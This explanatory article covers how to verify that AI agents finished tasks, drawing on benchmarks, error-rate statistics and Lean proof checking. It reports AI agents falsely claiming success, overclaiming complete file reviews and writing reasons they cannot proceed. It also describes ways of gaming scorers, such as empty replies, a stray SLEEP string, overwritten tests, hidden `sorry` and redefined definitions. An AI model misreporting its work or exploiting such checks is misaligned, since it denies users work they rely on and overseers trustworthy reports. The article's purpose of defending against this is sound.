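# Verifying That AI Agents Have Completed Their Tasks: Formal Proofs, Browser Tasks and Data Analyses

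## What it takes to show that an agent finished a task

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser, a command line or a company's order database. When it stops, it usually reports the result in a sentence or two, saying, for example, that it has booked the flight, fixed the bug or issued the refund. Verification means checking that report against evidence other than the report itself.

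When an agent wrongly reports that it has finished a task, the report looks the same as a correct one. A crash or a refusal prompts someone to return to the task, but after a false report of success, people treat the task as finished and discover the failure later, for example when a customer asks about missing money.

A trajectory is the recorded sequence of an agent's actions and what it observed after each one. The harness is the software that runs the agent on a task and scores the result. A verifier is any program, person or model judge outside the agent that decides whether the agent did the task. A model judge is a second language or vision model prompted to assess the agent's work. The verifier's decision on one attempt is its verdict, usually success or failure. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses a flight booking to distinguish an agent's claim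 from the outcome. The agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

### One refund, and three things that can disagree

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents, with a language model playing the customer. In one task the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, she will take whichever saves her more, and she wants to hear both amounts. The agent should make exactly one change to the shop's database, a return of the bottle with the refund going to her credit card. To verify the result, a short program compares the final database with one prepared in advance and searches the agent's messages for the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The attempt passes only if the databases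 match and both figures appear.

Suppose the agent tells Mei Davis that her refund is on its way, but the database holds no return. The program reports failure. This is a case of false success, in which an agent claims that a task is complete when the actual state shows it is not. If the agent files the return but quotes only one of the two amounts, the program still reports failure, even though the agent's claim about the refund matches the database. If the agent files the return and quotes both amounts but never asks her for the confirmation that the shop's policy requires, the program reports success. Yao and colleagues point out this gap and warn that a passing score may be necessary but not sufficient.

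A verifier can also judge an agent too harshly. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which its model Opus 4.5 failed the test as written, although it found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better deal than the task's writers had foreseen. We therefore need separate terms for what the agent claims, what state the world is in, and what the verifier concludes. We also need to distinguish outcome (whether the user's goal was reached) from process (how well the agent acted on the way).

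An agent can also finish a task without reporting that it has. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of agents acting in simulated physical environments, found that InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal state in 399 episodes but never reported it in 201 of them. Usually it kept wandering around instead.

### How often agents claim a success they did not achieve

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the fullest count of false success, drawing on two benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring). The first, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), is the successor to Yao's test. It keeps the airline and retail tasks and adds telephone support, where the simulated customer can also act, for instance by switching off airplane mode. Advani took 9,876 trajectories by eight model families from the public leaderboard and used the benchmark's own scoring program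 to determine whether each had succeeded. The program gives 1 if the final state meets the task's specification and 0 if not.

That left 1,730 failures. Advani sorted them by checking the agent's closing message against two lists of text patterns. One list covered claims of completion, such as "successfully" or "all set", and the other covered admissions of failure, such as "I cannot" or an offer to transfer the customer to a human. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 cases where the message matched both lists or neither.

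The second benchmark, AppWorld, avoids the doubts raised by sorting prose by keywords, because the agent finishes by writing "success" or "fail" into a status field. AppWorld simulates personal apps for email, payments, music and shopping, and its test programs inspect the apps' data after each run. Advani excluded two of the four agent designs because they write "success" whenever they finish, whatever happened, and also excluded runs that stopped without writing a status. Of the remaining 1,879 failures, 1,425 (75.8%) had the status "success".

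The figure covers two agent designs running GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, all now old models. It is also a share of failures, whereas a user who reads "success" needs to know the share of success claims that are false. By Advani's counts, the two designs wrote "success" 2,014 times, and about 71% of those claims were false. On τ²-bench, there were 8,146 real successes and 616 false ones, so about 7% of success claims were false if every real success closed with a claim. Success claims were far more reliable on τ²-bench, largely because agents there usually succeeded.

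The share of failures that models presented as successes varied widely, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking on τ²-bench, and from 67% for LLaMA-3 to 89% for DeepSeekCoder on AppWorld. The two benchmarks used different tasks and models, so comparing the 13% with the 89% would not be fair. Qwen3-Max-Thinking is a reasoning model, which writes out a chain of thought before it answers. Advani read those chains and found that, instead of checking the database as it should have, the model argued that its action ought to have worked.

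False success also varied by type of task, making up 45% of airline failures and 47% of retail failures, but only 3% in telephone support. An agent may be less likely to claim a repair when the customer can see that the phone still has no signal. Advani offers this as a hypothesis, since it rests on one domain and 15 cases.

Newer models still have the problem. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, on reviewing sets of files small enough to fit in the model's working memory. It compared each final report with the log of tool calls, and counted a file as touched if even one line unique to it had reached the model. Even by this standard, 67.9% of 1,140 runs left at least one file untouched. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the model claimed a complete review,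 and in another 27.5% it did not mention that the review was incomplete.

This measures whether the agent did the work it reported, regardless of the result's quality, which is slightly different from false success. The two are connected, though, as runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, against 32.4% for runs that touched every file. The rates should not be generalised to everyday work, because there were only five scenarios, and Smyth and colleagues designed them to make thoroughness difficult because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They suspect that training rewards the appearance of completion, but they did not test this.

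An agent can wrongly report success without intending to deceive. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged success response from the network, and declared the task finished without checking the order's status. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". Each step had worked, but the pull request it was supposed to update was tracking a different branch in another copy of the repository, so the pull request was not updated.

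### Why model judges believe the agent

A second model can read the trajectory and judge whether the agent finished the task. Advani tested this on about 300 τ²-bench trajectories with five judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Advani measured AUROC, which here is the probability that a judge rates a random false success as more likely to have failed than a random real success. Guessing scores 0.5. Sonnet got the best result, 0.640, when Advani deleted the agent's closing message. It scored 0.632 when given the full task specification, including the expected actions.

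Much of the judges' error comes from the agent's closing message. Three of the judges rated trajectories with confident completion language 0.27 to 0.36 points more "completed", on a scale from 0 to 1, than trajectories with admissions of failure, regardless of the actual outcome. False successes contain the same confident language, so these judges rate them higher too. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies did much better with the same text. When it flagged the most suspect tenth of trajectories, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge, although half of its flags were false alarms.

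On AppWorld, where agents write no closing message, the judges seemed to treat a long list of app calls as a sign of success, and the best judge scored 0.537. This part of the study is weaker evidence because the judges saw little more than the sequence of calls, and because it compared false successes with honest failures and included no real successes.

What the judge looks at may matter more than which model does the judging. In the robot tasks of *RUIBench* (2026), 82.1% of the failed episodes of Claude Code and 70.9% of those of Codex ended in a claim of completion. A fresh judge that saw only the final camera frames, which the agents had already received, recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. The evidence was in front of the agent all along. Still, a catch rate of this kind is only half of what one needs to know about a judge. A judge that rejected everything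 would catch 100%. (Browser judges, whose measured errors come up under browser and desktop tasks, raise the same difficulty.)

### Two error rates, and agreement beyond chance

Take 100 attempts at some task, of which 40 really succeeded, and an imaginary verifier with these verdicts:

| | Really succeeded | Really failed |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | 36 | 9 |
| Verifier rejects | 4 | 51 |

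The false positive rate is the share of real failures that the verifier accepts, here 9 of 60, or 15%. The false negative rate is the share of real successes that it rejects, here 4 of 40, or 10%. A program that passes an agent that did nothing produces a false positive, and *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) mentions a report that this happened in some tasks of the original τ-bench. Anthropic's flight-booking loophole was arguably a false negative.

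How far a user can trust an acceptance depends on how often the agent succeeds, as well as on these two rates. In the table, 9 of the 45 accepted attempts are bad, or one in five. If the same verifier checks 200 attempts of which only 20 succeeded, it will accept about 18 successes and 27 failures, so most of its acceptances will be wrong. The verifier's errors also affect the reported success rate, which is 45% in the table when the true rate is 40%. One can correct for this if both error rates are known.

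An agent's claim about its own work can be scored in the same way as a verifier's verdict. *CodeActionBench* (2026) did this for robot-manipulation programs, with 75 attempts for each of three configurations. The agents rarely denied a success but often left failures unreported. They correctly claimed 54 of 55, 36 of 37, and 30 of 34 successes, and correctly reported 14 of 20, 14 of 38, and 12 of 41 failures.

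To measure error rates someone has to know the truth, and often the best available truth is a human label. Researchers then report how well the verifier agrees with the human. Raw agreement flatters. In the example above, a verifier that rejected everything would agree with the truth 60% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater says "success". *Measuring agreement among several raters* explains the ratio as the two raters' agreement beyond chance, divided by the agreement beyond chance that perfect raters would reach. In the table, P_o is 0.87. The verifier accepts 45% of attempts and 40% really succeed, so P_e is 0.45 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.60, or 0.51. Kappa is therefore 0.73, compared with 0 for the verifier that rejects everything.

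Advani used kappa to check the keyword lists. A human labelled 200 of the failures and agreed with the lists on 91.5% of them. The reported kappa is 0.86, though the published counts give about 0.84. Either value indicates good agreement, but the sample left out the 361 ambiguous messages, which were harder to classify.

Kappa depends on how common successes are in the sample, so a figure from one benchmark does not apply to another. It does not show whether a verifier accepts too much or rejects too much. It also measures only agreement, so a human and a model judge who both believe the agent's closing message will agree even when that message is false.

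### When checking is easier than doing

Routine verification is practical because checking a result often takes far less work than producing it. Solving a hard Sudoku takes search and backtracking, but checking a filled grid takes only 27 short inspections, one for each row, column and box, plus a check that the printed numbers are unchanged. A program of a few lines can do this without being able to solve the puzzle. Similarly, finding a mathematical proof may take years, but once someone has written out every step in a formal language, a program can test each one against fixed rules.

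When a task is harder to do than to check, a simple verifier can supervise an agent more capable than itself. Some benchmark designers look for such tasks. Anthropic cites the example of BrowseComp, a set of questions about obscure facts on the open web whose answers are hard to find but easy to check.

Checking a research judgement takes most of the work of making it. Suppose an agent surveys the evidence on a drug and concludes that the evidence is weak. To check that conclusion, a reader has to know which studies the survey left out, how much each study should count, and what "weak" means to the people who will use the conclusion. Anthropic notes that experts may disagree on whether a synthesis is comprehensive, and that the correct answer changes as the underlying sources change. A second model's verdict is another opinion, and people need to know its error rates before they rely on it.

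Claims of absence are similarly hard to verify, even in technical work. An agent can easily write "This repository has no security holes", but checking that directly means repeating the audit. Smyth's planted defects are one way around this in a test: if the agent missed a hole that the examiner put there, its clean report deserves little trust. But this method doesn't tell the owner of a real repository whether the audit found everything.

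### Four kinds of evidence

A proof, when one is available, is the most conclusive evidence that an agent finished a task. In Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians write statements and proofs as code, a small core program called the kernel checks every step. The check is the same whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof, and however confident the accompanying message sounds. But the kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

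Most office work doesn't produce a proof, but much of it changes the state of a system, such as a row in a database, a file on a disk or a setting on a phone. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) describes final-state evaluation as a single yes-or-no check of whether the run ended in a state equivalent to a target state. Barres and colleagues often need less than a complete target. Their telephone tasks use assertions, small functions that each test one condition, such as whether the customer's service is connected. Because these checks test only the final state, the agent can choose its own route, but they don't detect mistakes along the way, such as processing the return that Mei Davis never confirmed.

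The verifier has to run or display software, web pages, charts and slides, because the stored file is a poor guide to whether they work. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of coding agents, takes real bug reports and accepts a fix only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others. Displaying the product can expose errors that inspecting the code would miss. In another case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, an agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. The edit itself was correct, but the refreshed page would have shown that it had no effect, because the page still requested 100 results each time.

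A data analysis often ends in a single number, and a reader cannot tell from the number alone whether the agent computed it or made it up. The evidence is the execution record, which consists of the saved code, inputs, outputs and order of steps from which someone can trace or recompute the result. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of such records, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a correct final answer does not show which evidence supported it. They also distinguish what influenced an answer from what supports it, since a tool's output can influence an agent's decision without justifying it. If the agent can edit the record, the record is not independent evidence, and Wang and colleagues found little reporting of records protected against tampering.

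## Setting the success condition before the run

Someone has to write the success condition before a database or a test run can show whether an agent met it. The condition is best written before the run, because a judge who has seen the result may fit the criteria to it. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found that a model judge tailored its scoring criteria to what the agent had done when it wrote and applied them in a single step. They therefore had the judge write the criteria from the task alone.

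Anthropic suggests defining success so that two experts, working independently, would reach the same verdict on the same attempt. The agent also needs to know everything the verifier will check. Some tasks in Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, required a script but didn't specify where to save it, while the tests checked only one location, so an agent could fail through no fault of its own.

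### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of validity in tests of agents. A test has task validity if the agents that can solve the task are exactly those with the ability the designers want to measure. A driving test in an empty car park has poor task validity, because people who can't handle traffic will pass. A test has outcome validity if a positive verdict means that the agent really solved the task. A driving test has poor outcome validity if the examiner isn't watching the candidate drive.

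Under the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, designers should make tasks valid by stating tool versions, clearing leftover files between runs, preventing the agent from accessing the answers, freezing the environment, and supplying an automatic solution to show that the task is possible.

The checks for outcome validity depend on the kind of evidence the verifier uses. A verifier that searches text for an answer should accept rewordings, account for negation, and reject a response that lists every possible answer. A verifier that compares states should accept every state a successful agent could reach, check things the agent should have left unchanged, and require more than a trivial change. Designers should measure how much of the code their tests exercise and how accurate any model judge is. The checklist also covers reporting, including whether a benchmark publishes scores for people and for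 trivial agents. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies the checklist to its own benchmark and names the lack of a human-researcher baseline as the main gap.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven had faults in outcome validity, and all ten fell short in reporting.

The most striking fault was in τ-bench, the customer-service test that Mei Davis's refund came from. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the airline's rules don't allow anyone to change. The agent should look up the ticket, apply the rules and refuse. But the scoring program only checked that the database had not changed, so an agent that returned an empty response passed. This do-nothing agent scored 6% on the retail tasks and 38% on the airline tasks, where an agent running GPT-4o scored 35%. Another trivial agent,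 which put all the data into its reply, scored 9.6% on the retail tasks and 40% on the airline tasks.

The errors in other benchmarks went in both directions:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Random test inputs varied in value but not in shape or memory layout | Correctness overstated by about 31 points |
| WebArena (website tasks) | Text matching ignored irrelevant extra content, and nobody had validated the model judge | Overstated by 1.4–5.2% |
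| OSWorld (desktop tasks), Chrome section | Websites had changed since release, breaking 13 of 46 tasks | Understated by 28 points for one agent |
| SWE-Lancer (paid programming jobs) | The agent could overwrite the test files | 100% possible without doing any work |

CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit real weaknesses in web applications, used success conditions that looked reasonable but that agents could meet without carrying out the attack. In one type of attack, the attacker makes the database pause if a guess about its contents is right, and learns the answer from the delay. The verifier searched the database's log for the pause command, SLEEP. An agent could pass by writing SLEEP anywhere in a query, even if the database never executed it, which inflated performance by 32.5%. In another attack, the agent had to make the application contact a forbidden server, but it could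 pass by contacting the server itself. Zhu and colleagues noticed that agents passed this test suspiciously often, and success rates fell by 10% after they closed the shortcut. Overall, they report that the checklist reduced CVE-Bench's overestimation of performance by 33 percentage points.

These figures describe the benchmarks as they stood in 2025. The project page for UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist* announces a patch that stops the do-nothing agent from scoring 38% on the airline tasks. *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a later selection, keeps only 26 of the original 50 tasks because the rest had other faults: wrong answer keys, answer keys that break the airline's policy, ambiguous instructions or travel dates already in the past.

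### End state, required steps and side effects

A success condition can specify the state the agent should leave behind, the steps it should take, or both. Anthropic advises against requiring a particular sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid routes the designers didn't expect. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) follows this approach in 507 business tasks. It compares the final records with a prepared target and lets the agent look things up in any order or recover from a failed call.

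However, some steps are part of what the user wants, such as being asked to confirm a return in Mei Davis's case. The condition should include any step that protects the customer or that the law requires, and the verifier will need evidence of it from the trajectory. Other steps are better left out, or scored separately as process.

The success condition should also cover what the agent must leave alone. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and listed the permitted changes separately from the goal. Of the runs that met the goal, 12.8% also made a change the user hadn't authorised, such as commenting on an internal ticket when asked only to reply to a customer. That figure includes ambiguous requests, where any change counted as a violation because the agent should have asked a question first. On clear requests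 the figure was 4.1%, which is a better estimate of how often a verifier that checks only the goal would miss an unwanted change.

Some side effects may be tolerable, since few users would object if the agent marked an email as read. *Task Success Is Not Enough* exempts a short list of bookkeeping changes, and it measures whether the agent had permission for a change, not whether the change did harm. Rosset and colleagues focus on side effects that matter to the user, such as buying an unwanted warranty along with the right product. They almost always count these as outcome failures, and reduce the process score according to how serious they are. Treating such side effects as failures seems the right default for any agent that can spend money or send messages.

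### One accepted answer or many

Many tasks have more than one right answer. One question in BIRD, a benchmark for writing database queries, is which country has the smallest population. If several countries tie, one reasonable query returns all of them and another returns just one, but the verifier compares the output with that of a single prepared query. Rounding can cause a similar problem. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, partly because the scoring program rejected "96.12" when the reference answer was "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after the company fixed this and other faults and gave the model a less restrictive harness, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from fixing the rounding problem.

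Designers can list the acceptable answers or define a property that any right answer must have. But a check that is too loose can accept wrong answers. One WebArena task is to find how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to the airport. The expected answer is 63 minutes. An agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53, and the model judge accepted it.

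### All-or-nothing or partial credit

An all-or-nothing verdict suits users, who usually want to know whether they still have to do something. But it gives a zero both to an agent that did nothing and to one that missed the last of thirty steps. Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts, since a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but doesn't issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests long desktop tasks, replaced its predecessor's pass-or-fail scoring for this reason and has an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task.

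*RSIAgent* (2026) reports both kinds of score. If each of N tasks receives a score s between 0 and 1, they are:

Partial = 100 × (sum of all the scores s) / N

Binary = 100 × (number of tasks with s = 1) / N

Partial and binary scores can differ widely. On OSWorld 2.0, the larger model in *Qwen-CUA* (2026) scored 53.3 on the partial measure and 21.2 on the binary one. A partial score near 50 doesn't necessarily mean that an agent finishes about half its tasks. An agent can score 50 on the partial measure by finishing half its tasks and making no progress on the rest, which gives a binary score of 50, or by getting halfway through every task, which gives a binary score of 0.

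Partial credit also requires someone to decide what each part is worth. This is easiest when a finished part is useful on its own, as with the 340 named targets of a textbook formalization, but a half-finished flight booking is no use to the traveller. Evaluators should therefore use the binary score to judge whether the agent finished, and developers can use the partial score to see where it stopped.

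### When the environment blocks the agent

Suppose an agent finds the right product, but the shop requires a login that the user never supplied. Rosset and colleagues record an outcome failure, because the user doesn't have the product, but give full marks for process. They don't give full process marks to an agent that gives up after one failed attempt, which they treat as an avoidable mistake.

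If the test equipment breaks, we learn nothing about the agent from the run. Zhu and colleagues recommend detecting such interruptions and stopping the evaluation. RSIAgent instead scored one OSWorld 2.0 task as zero after its setup failed. With 82 tasks, this lowers the overall score by at most 1.2 points, and readers can allow for it because the rule is stated.

Sometimes a task is impossible, for example because every flight is full, and the best result is an accurate report that it can't be done. The success condition must then require that report, or it will repeat τ-bench's mistake. Designers also need to check that the task is in fact impossible. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) removed seemingly essential tools from existing tasks. Even the best of nine models wrongly carried on with 23.5% of the supposedly infeasible tasks, but GPT-5.5 was also scored as completing 223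 of them, presumably because some had another solution or a verifier that was too lenient.

### From "book the cheapest flight" to a checkable condition

Rosset and colleagues use the sample goal of booking the cheapest available flight from Seattle to Boston on June 3rd. This is already much clearer than "book the cheapest flight", but it still needs a condition. Here are four drafts, with invented details:

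| Draft condition | Wrong results it accepts | Right results it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent says it has booked the cheapest flight | No booking at all; any flight at any price | A correct booking that the agent doesn't report |
| 2. The account holds a new Seattle–Boston reservation | The wrong day; a dearer flight; two reservations; added insurance | An accurate report that every flight is full |
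| 3. The account exactly matches a prepared copy with a seat on flight 212 | Flight 212 after another flight has become cheaper | A different flight at the same lowest price; the new cheapest flight; an accurate report that every flight is full |
| 4. The full condition below | A 14-hour layover that the user would have refused | A cheaper ticket from another website |

The fourth draft reads:

> The account holds exactly one new reservation, in the user's name, for one adult in economy from Seattle to Boston, leaving on June 3 local time. The total price, including compulsory fees, was the lowest available on the named booking site when the agent paid, according to the fares the harness saved at that moment. Nothing else in the account has changed, and there are no other charges. If no seats were available, the account is unchanged and the agent has told the user so.

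The user has to resolve the remaining errors. If they won't accept a long layover, for example, the condition needs a limit on travel time. Naming a site is a compromise, because Rosset and colleagues assume that people care more about getting the booking than about which platform the agent used, unless they say otherwise. But without a named site, "cheapest" would mean cheapest anywhere, which nobody could check.

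### Three trial runs

Before testing a real agent, whoever wrote the condition should run three scripted ones whose correct verdicts are known.

The first does nothing and should fail every task. In the flight example, when all the flights are full, it correctly leaves the account unchanged but fails because it doesn't tell the user they are full. A version that says everything it should but changes nothing is also worth adding.

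The second carries out a known correct solution and should pass. A pass shows that the task is possible and the verifier can recognise success. This check matters most for tasks that no agent has passed, which *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) warns may be faulty rather than hard. Anthropic says a 0% pass rate over many attempts by a frontier model usually means the task is broken. Also running a different correct solution, such as booking another flight at the same price, would expose the flaw in draft 3.

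The third is nearly correct and should fail. It should differ from the right result in only one respect, such as the second-cheapest fare, a departure on June 4, or the right flight with insurance added. Each part of the condition needs its own near miss, because otherwise the verifier could fail to check that part without anyone noticing. OSWorld 2.0 tests its model judges on correct final states and on wrong ones that are easily mistaken for them. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) deliberately altered each database and confirmed that the scoring program detected the damage.

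Scripted agents only test for mistakes that someone has thought of. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) therefore also runs several real agents before admitting a task, and its designers read the trajectories for shortcuts and for reasonable answers that the verifier rejects. (Deliberate attacks on the scorer need further precautions.)

*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) measured how well such trial runs work by planting seven kinds of fault in scoring programs. The do-nothing and talk-only runs made 15 detections that no other check made. Running the known correct solution caught nothing that the other checks missed, although only one of the seven kinds of fault made a scorer too strict about wording.

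Chen also found a real fault in the scoring. To find the expected result, τ-bench's scoring program resets the database, applies the correct solution, and leaves the database in that state. This does no harm in τ-bench's own harness, which uses the verdict immediately. But Chen's harness scored each run again afterwards, so it checked the correct solution instead of the agent's work. An agent that changed nothing and said goodbye could pass the database check. When Chen replayed the 4,320 recorded runs on a clean database, the success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from first to third among the four agents. Trial runs therefore have to go through the same harness that will produce the final figures, even if the scoring program worked correctly in another one.

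## Checking a repository of formal proofs

An agent that formalizes mathematics usually produces a repository, a folder of code files with a history of every change. Whoever receives it has to decide whether the proofs are complete and valid.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean treats a mathematical statement as a type, like "whole number" or "text" in an ordinary programming language, and a proof as an expression of that type. To check a proof, Lean works out the expression's type and compares it with the statement, much as a compiler checks that a function declared to return a number does return one.

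Here is a complete theorem in two lines:

```lean
theorem add_swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := by
  grind
```

The first line names the theorem and states that a + b equals b + a for all natural numbers a and b. The second calls a tactic, a program that searches for a proof. The statement comes from the release notes for version 4.33.0 (Lean, 2026), which list `grind` among four suggested ways to prove it.

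The tactic builds an expression called the proof term and passes it to the kernel, which checks that the whole term has the type on the first line. If a bug in `grind` produced an invalid term, the kernel would reject it. Mathematicians can therefore use large and complicated tactics while trusting only the kernel.

If we replace `grind` with `sorry`, Lean prints a warning but still compiles the file, and later theorems can use `add_swap` as though someone had proved it. This lets people sketch a long argument first and fill in the proofs later, but it also means a successful build doesn't show that the proofs are complete.

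### A textbook in one week

A repository of formal proofs can contain a lot of code to check. In *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026) used RepoProver, a system from Meta, to translate a graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics, more than 500 pages long, into Lean. In one week, about 30,000 runs of Claude 4.5 Opus agents produced about 130,000 lines of code with 5,900 declarations (named definitions, theorems and the like).

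Gloeckle and colleagues estimate that the cost was around $100,000. The estimate is rough because their logs didn't record how often the agents reused text, for which the provider charges less. At full price, the cost would have been $430,000.

These numbers don't measure whether the agents formalized the book, so Gloeckle and colleagues used 340 definitions and theorems from the source text as targets, to "not mistake activity for achievement". A language model picked the targets chapter by chapter, leaving out lemmas that only served a larger proof. By the end of the week, the repository contained statements and proofs of all 340.

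The number of lines would have been a poor substitute. Agents working on three chapters each defined the same data type, and one version came with 8,000 lines of supporting code. This duplication raised the line count without formalizing any more of the book, and removing a duplicate would have improved the repository but lowered the count. Counting every declaration would have had the same fault and given people far more statements to review.

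Each agent worked on its own copy of the repository and submitted its changes as a pull request, a proposal to merge them into the shared version. Sketcher agents wrote the definitions and statements with `sorry` in place of each proof, and prover agents filled in the proofs. A change could enter the shared version only if it merged without conflicts, the whole repository still built, and two reviewer agents approved it. One reviewer compared the statements with the textbook, and the other assessed the quality of the code. Either could reject the change or send it back for revision, up to ten times. Of the 30,046 runs, 13,602 were reviews and 3,490 ended with a merged change.

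The build rejected any proof that the kernel couldn't check, but it had to allow `sorry` so that the provers had sketches to work from. The same model that wrote the code also judged whether it matched the textbook. Gloeckle and colleagues spot-checked the key statements and acknowledge that some may not match the book.

Correct but unnecessary work could also pass. The instructions told agents not to prove theorems that the book only cites, but when an agent stated such a theorem without marking it as cited, prover agents treated the missing proof as a task. For Kasteleyn's formula for counting domino tilings, agents began to develop the theory behind it. Developing such theory is often much harder than translating a proof from the book, and a lemma in it can build and pass review without helping to complete any of the 340 targets.

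A change to the agents' prompts led to a cleanup, and Gloeckle and colleagues added agents only to track the targets. These agents didn't look deeply enough into the harder problems, so the researchers stopped the run a few times and had separate agents report on each remaining target, where `sorry` still appeared, and which proofs depended on it. Stricter rules also had a drawback. When agents had to document whatever was blocking them, some became what the researchers call "LLM bureaucrats", writing up reasons why they couldn't proceed.

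### Accepting a proof from an untrusted agent

*AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) lists three common ways in which AI-written code compiles without proving the claimed theorem: it contains `sorry`, assumes an unsound axiom, or proves a different statement.

FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark of open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, has a procedure that covers all three. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, give each agent a conjecture in Lean and ask for a proof of it or of its negation. Nobody knows the answers, so there is no key to compare with. They use Comparator, a checker from the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, which designed it to withstand submitters who try to cheat. In order, the steps are:

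1. Set aside a trusted statement. Before the run, the evaluator saves a copy of the theorem's statement, and of every definition it depends on, where the agent can't edit them. Comparator requires the submitted theorem to match this copy exactly, which catches an agent that proves an easier theorem with a similar name. The definitions have to match too. Otherwise, an agent trying to prove that there are infinitely many twin primes could redefine "prime" as "odd" and finish in a few lines.

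2. Build from source in a clean environment. The agent works in its own container, a sealed-off computing environment, where it can alter anything, including Lean itself. Only its source code leaves the container. Comparator compiles that code in a second container with an untouched copy of Lean, so any tampering in the first one has no effect.

3. Reject `sorry`. A text search might miss a `sorry` in some distant file. But Lean turns each one into an axiom, `sorryAx`, and keeps track of the axioms that a theorem depends on, however indirectly. A list of the target theorem's axioms therefore reveals any gap in its proof.

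4. Allow only the three standard axioms. The first, `propext`, makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets a proof group related objects together and treat them as equal, and `Classical.choice` lets it pick an element from any non-empty collection. Any further axiom might be the theorem itself under another name. This rule also excludes `native_decide`, a tactic that relies on compiled code where the kernel would normally do the checking, because it adds an axiom of its own.

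5. Replay the proof through a fresh kernel. During a build, code can switch off the kernel's checks or insert a declaration that the kernel has never seen, and a faulty tactic can produce an invalid proof term. Comparator ignores the results of the agent's own compilation and sends the entire submission through the kernel again.

6. Isolate the checker. A Lean file can run arbitrary programs while it compiles, so a submission could try to overwrite the verdict. Comparator compiles it in a sandbox with tightly restricted write access and computes the verdict outside. Neither container has network access.

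The isolation has to be in place before the build in step 2 begins. An evaluator can also use the scripted trial runs here, submitting a file with a hidden `sorry`, a file with an extra axiom and a file with one altered definition to confirm that the checker rejects all three.

After these steps, according to Adamczewski and Bloom, one still has to trust the Lean kernel, Comparator and its sandbox. One also has to trust that the statement from step 1 means what the mathematician intended. This matters for a repository like RepoProver's, where the agents wrote the Lean statements themselves. Before Comparator could check that work, a person would have to approve Lean versions of the 340 targets and the definitions behind them.

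A rejection gives much less information than an acceptance. The proof may be wrong, it may have one small gap, or the checker may have run out of time. If an agent finds no proof, the conjecture could still be true. For this reason, FrontierMath Erdős counts a false conjecture as solved only when the agent proves its negation.

### Faster and slower checkers

Comparator is slow, and there are several lighter alternatives. The oldest of Lean's strict checkers, lean4checker, replays a compiled file through the kernel but doesn't compare it with a trusted statement. So it can confirm that a repository contains valid proofs, but not that any of them proves the theorem in question. The developers have since built it into Lean as `leanchecker`.

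SafeVerify, an open-source tool, adapts lean4checker and adds the comparison and the limit on axioms. The checker in AXLE, a free online service from the company Axiom Math, also makes the comparison and limits the axioms, but skips the replay.

| Checker | Compares with a trusted statement | Limits axioms | Replays through the kernel | Median time per submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary build | No | No | No | – |
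| lean4checker | No | No | Yes | – |
| AXLE's `verify_proof` | Yes | Yes | No | 0.97 s |
| SafeVerify | Yes | Yes | Yes | 10.1 s |
| Comparator | Yes | Yes | Yes | 95.7 s |

Xin and colleagues measured these times by running three of the checkers on 1,000 requests from AXLE's traffic. Comparator failed to finish 62 of them within ten minutes, and an evaluator should record such cases as no verdict. AXLE and Comparator agreed on the other 938, accepting 58 submissions and rejecting 880.

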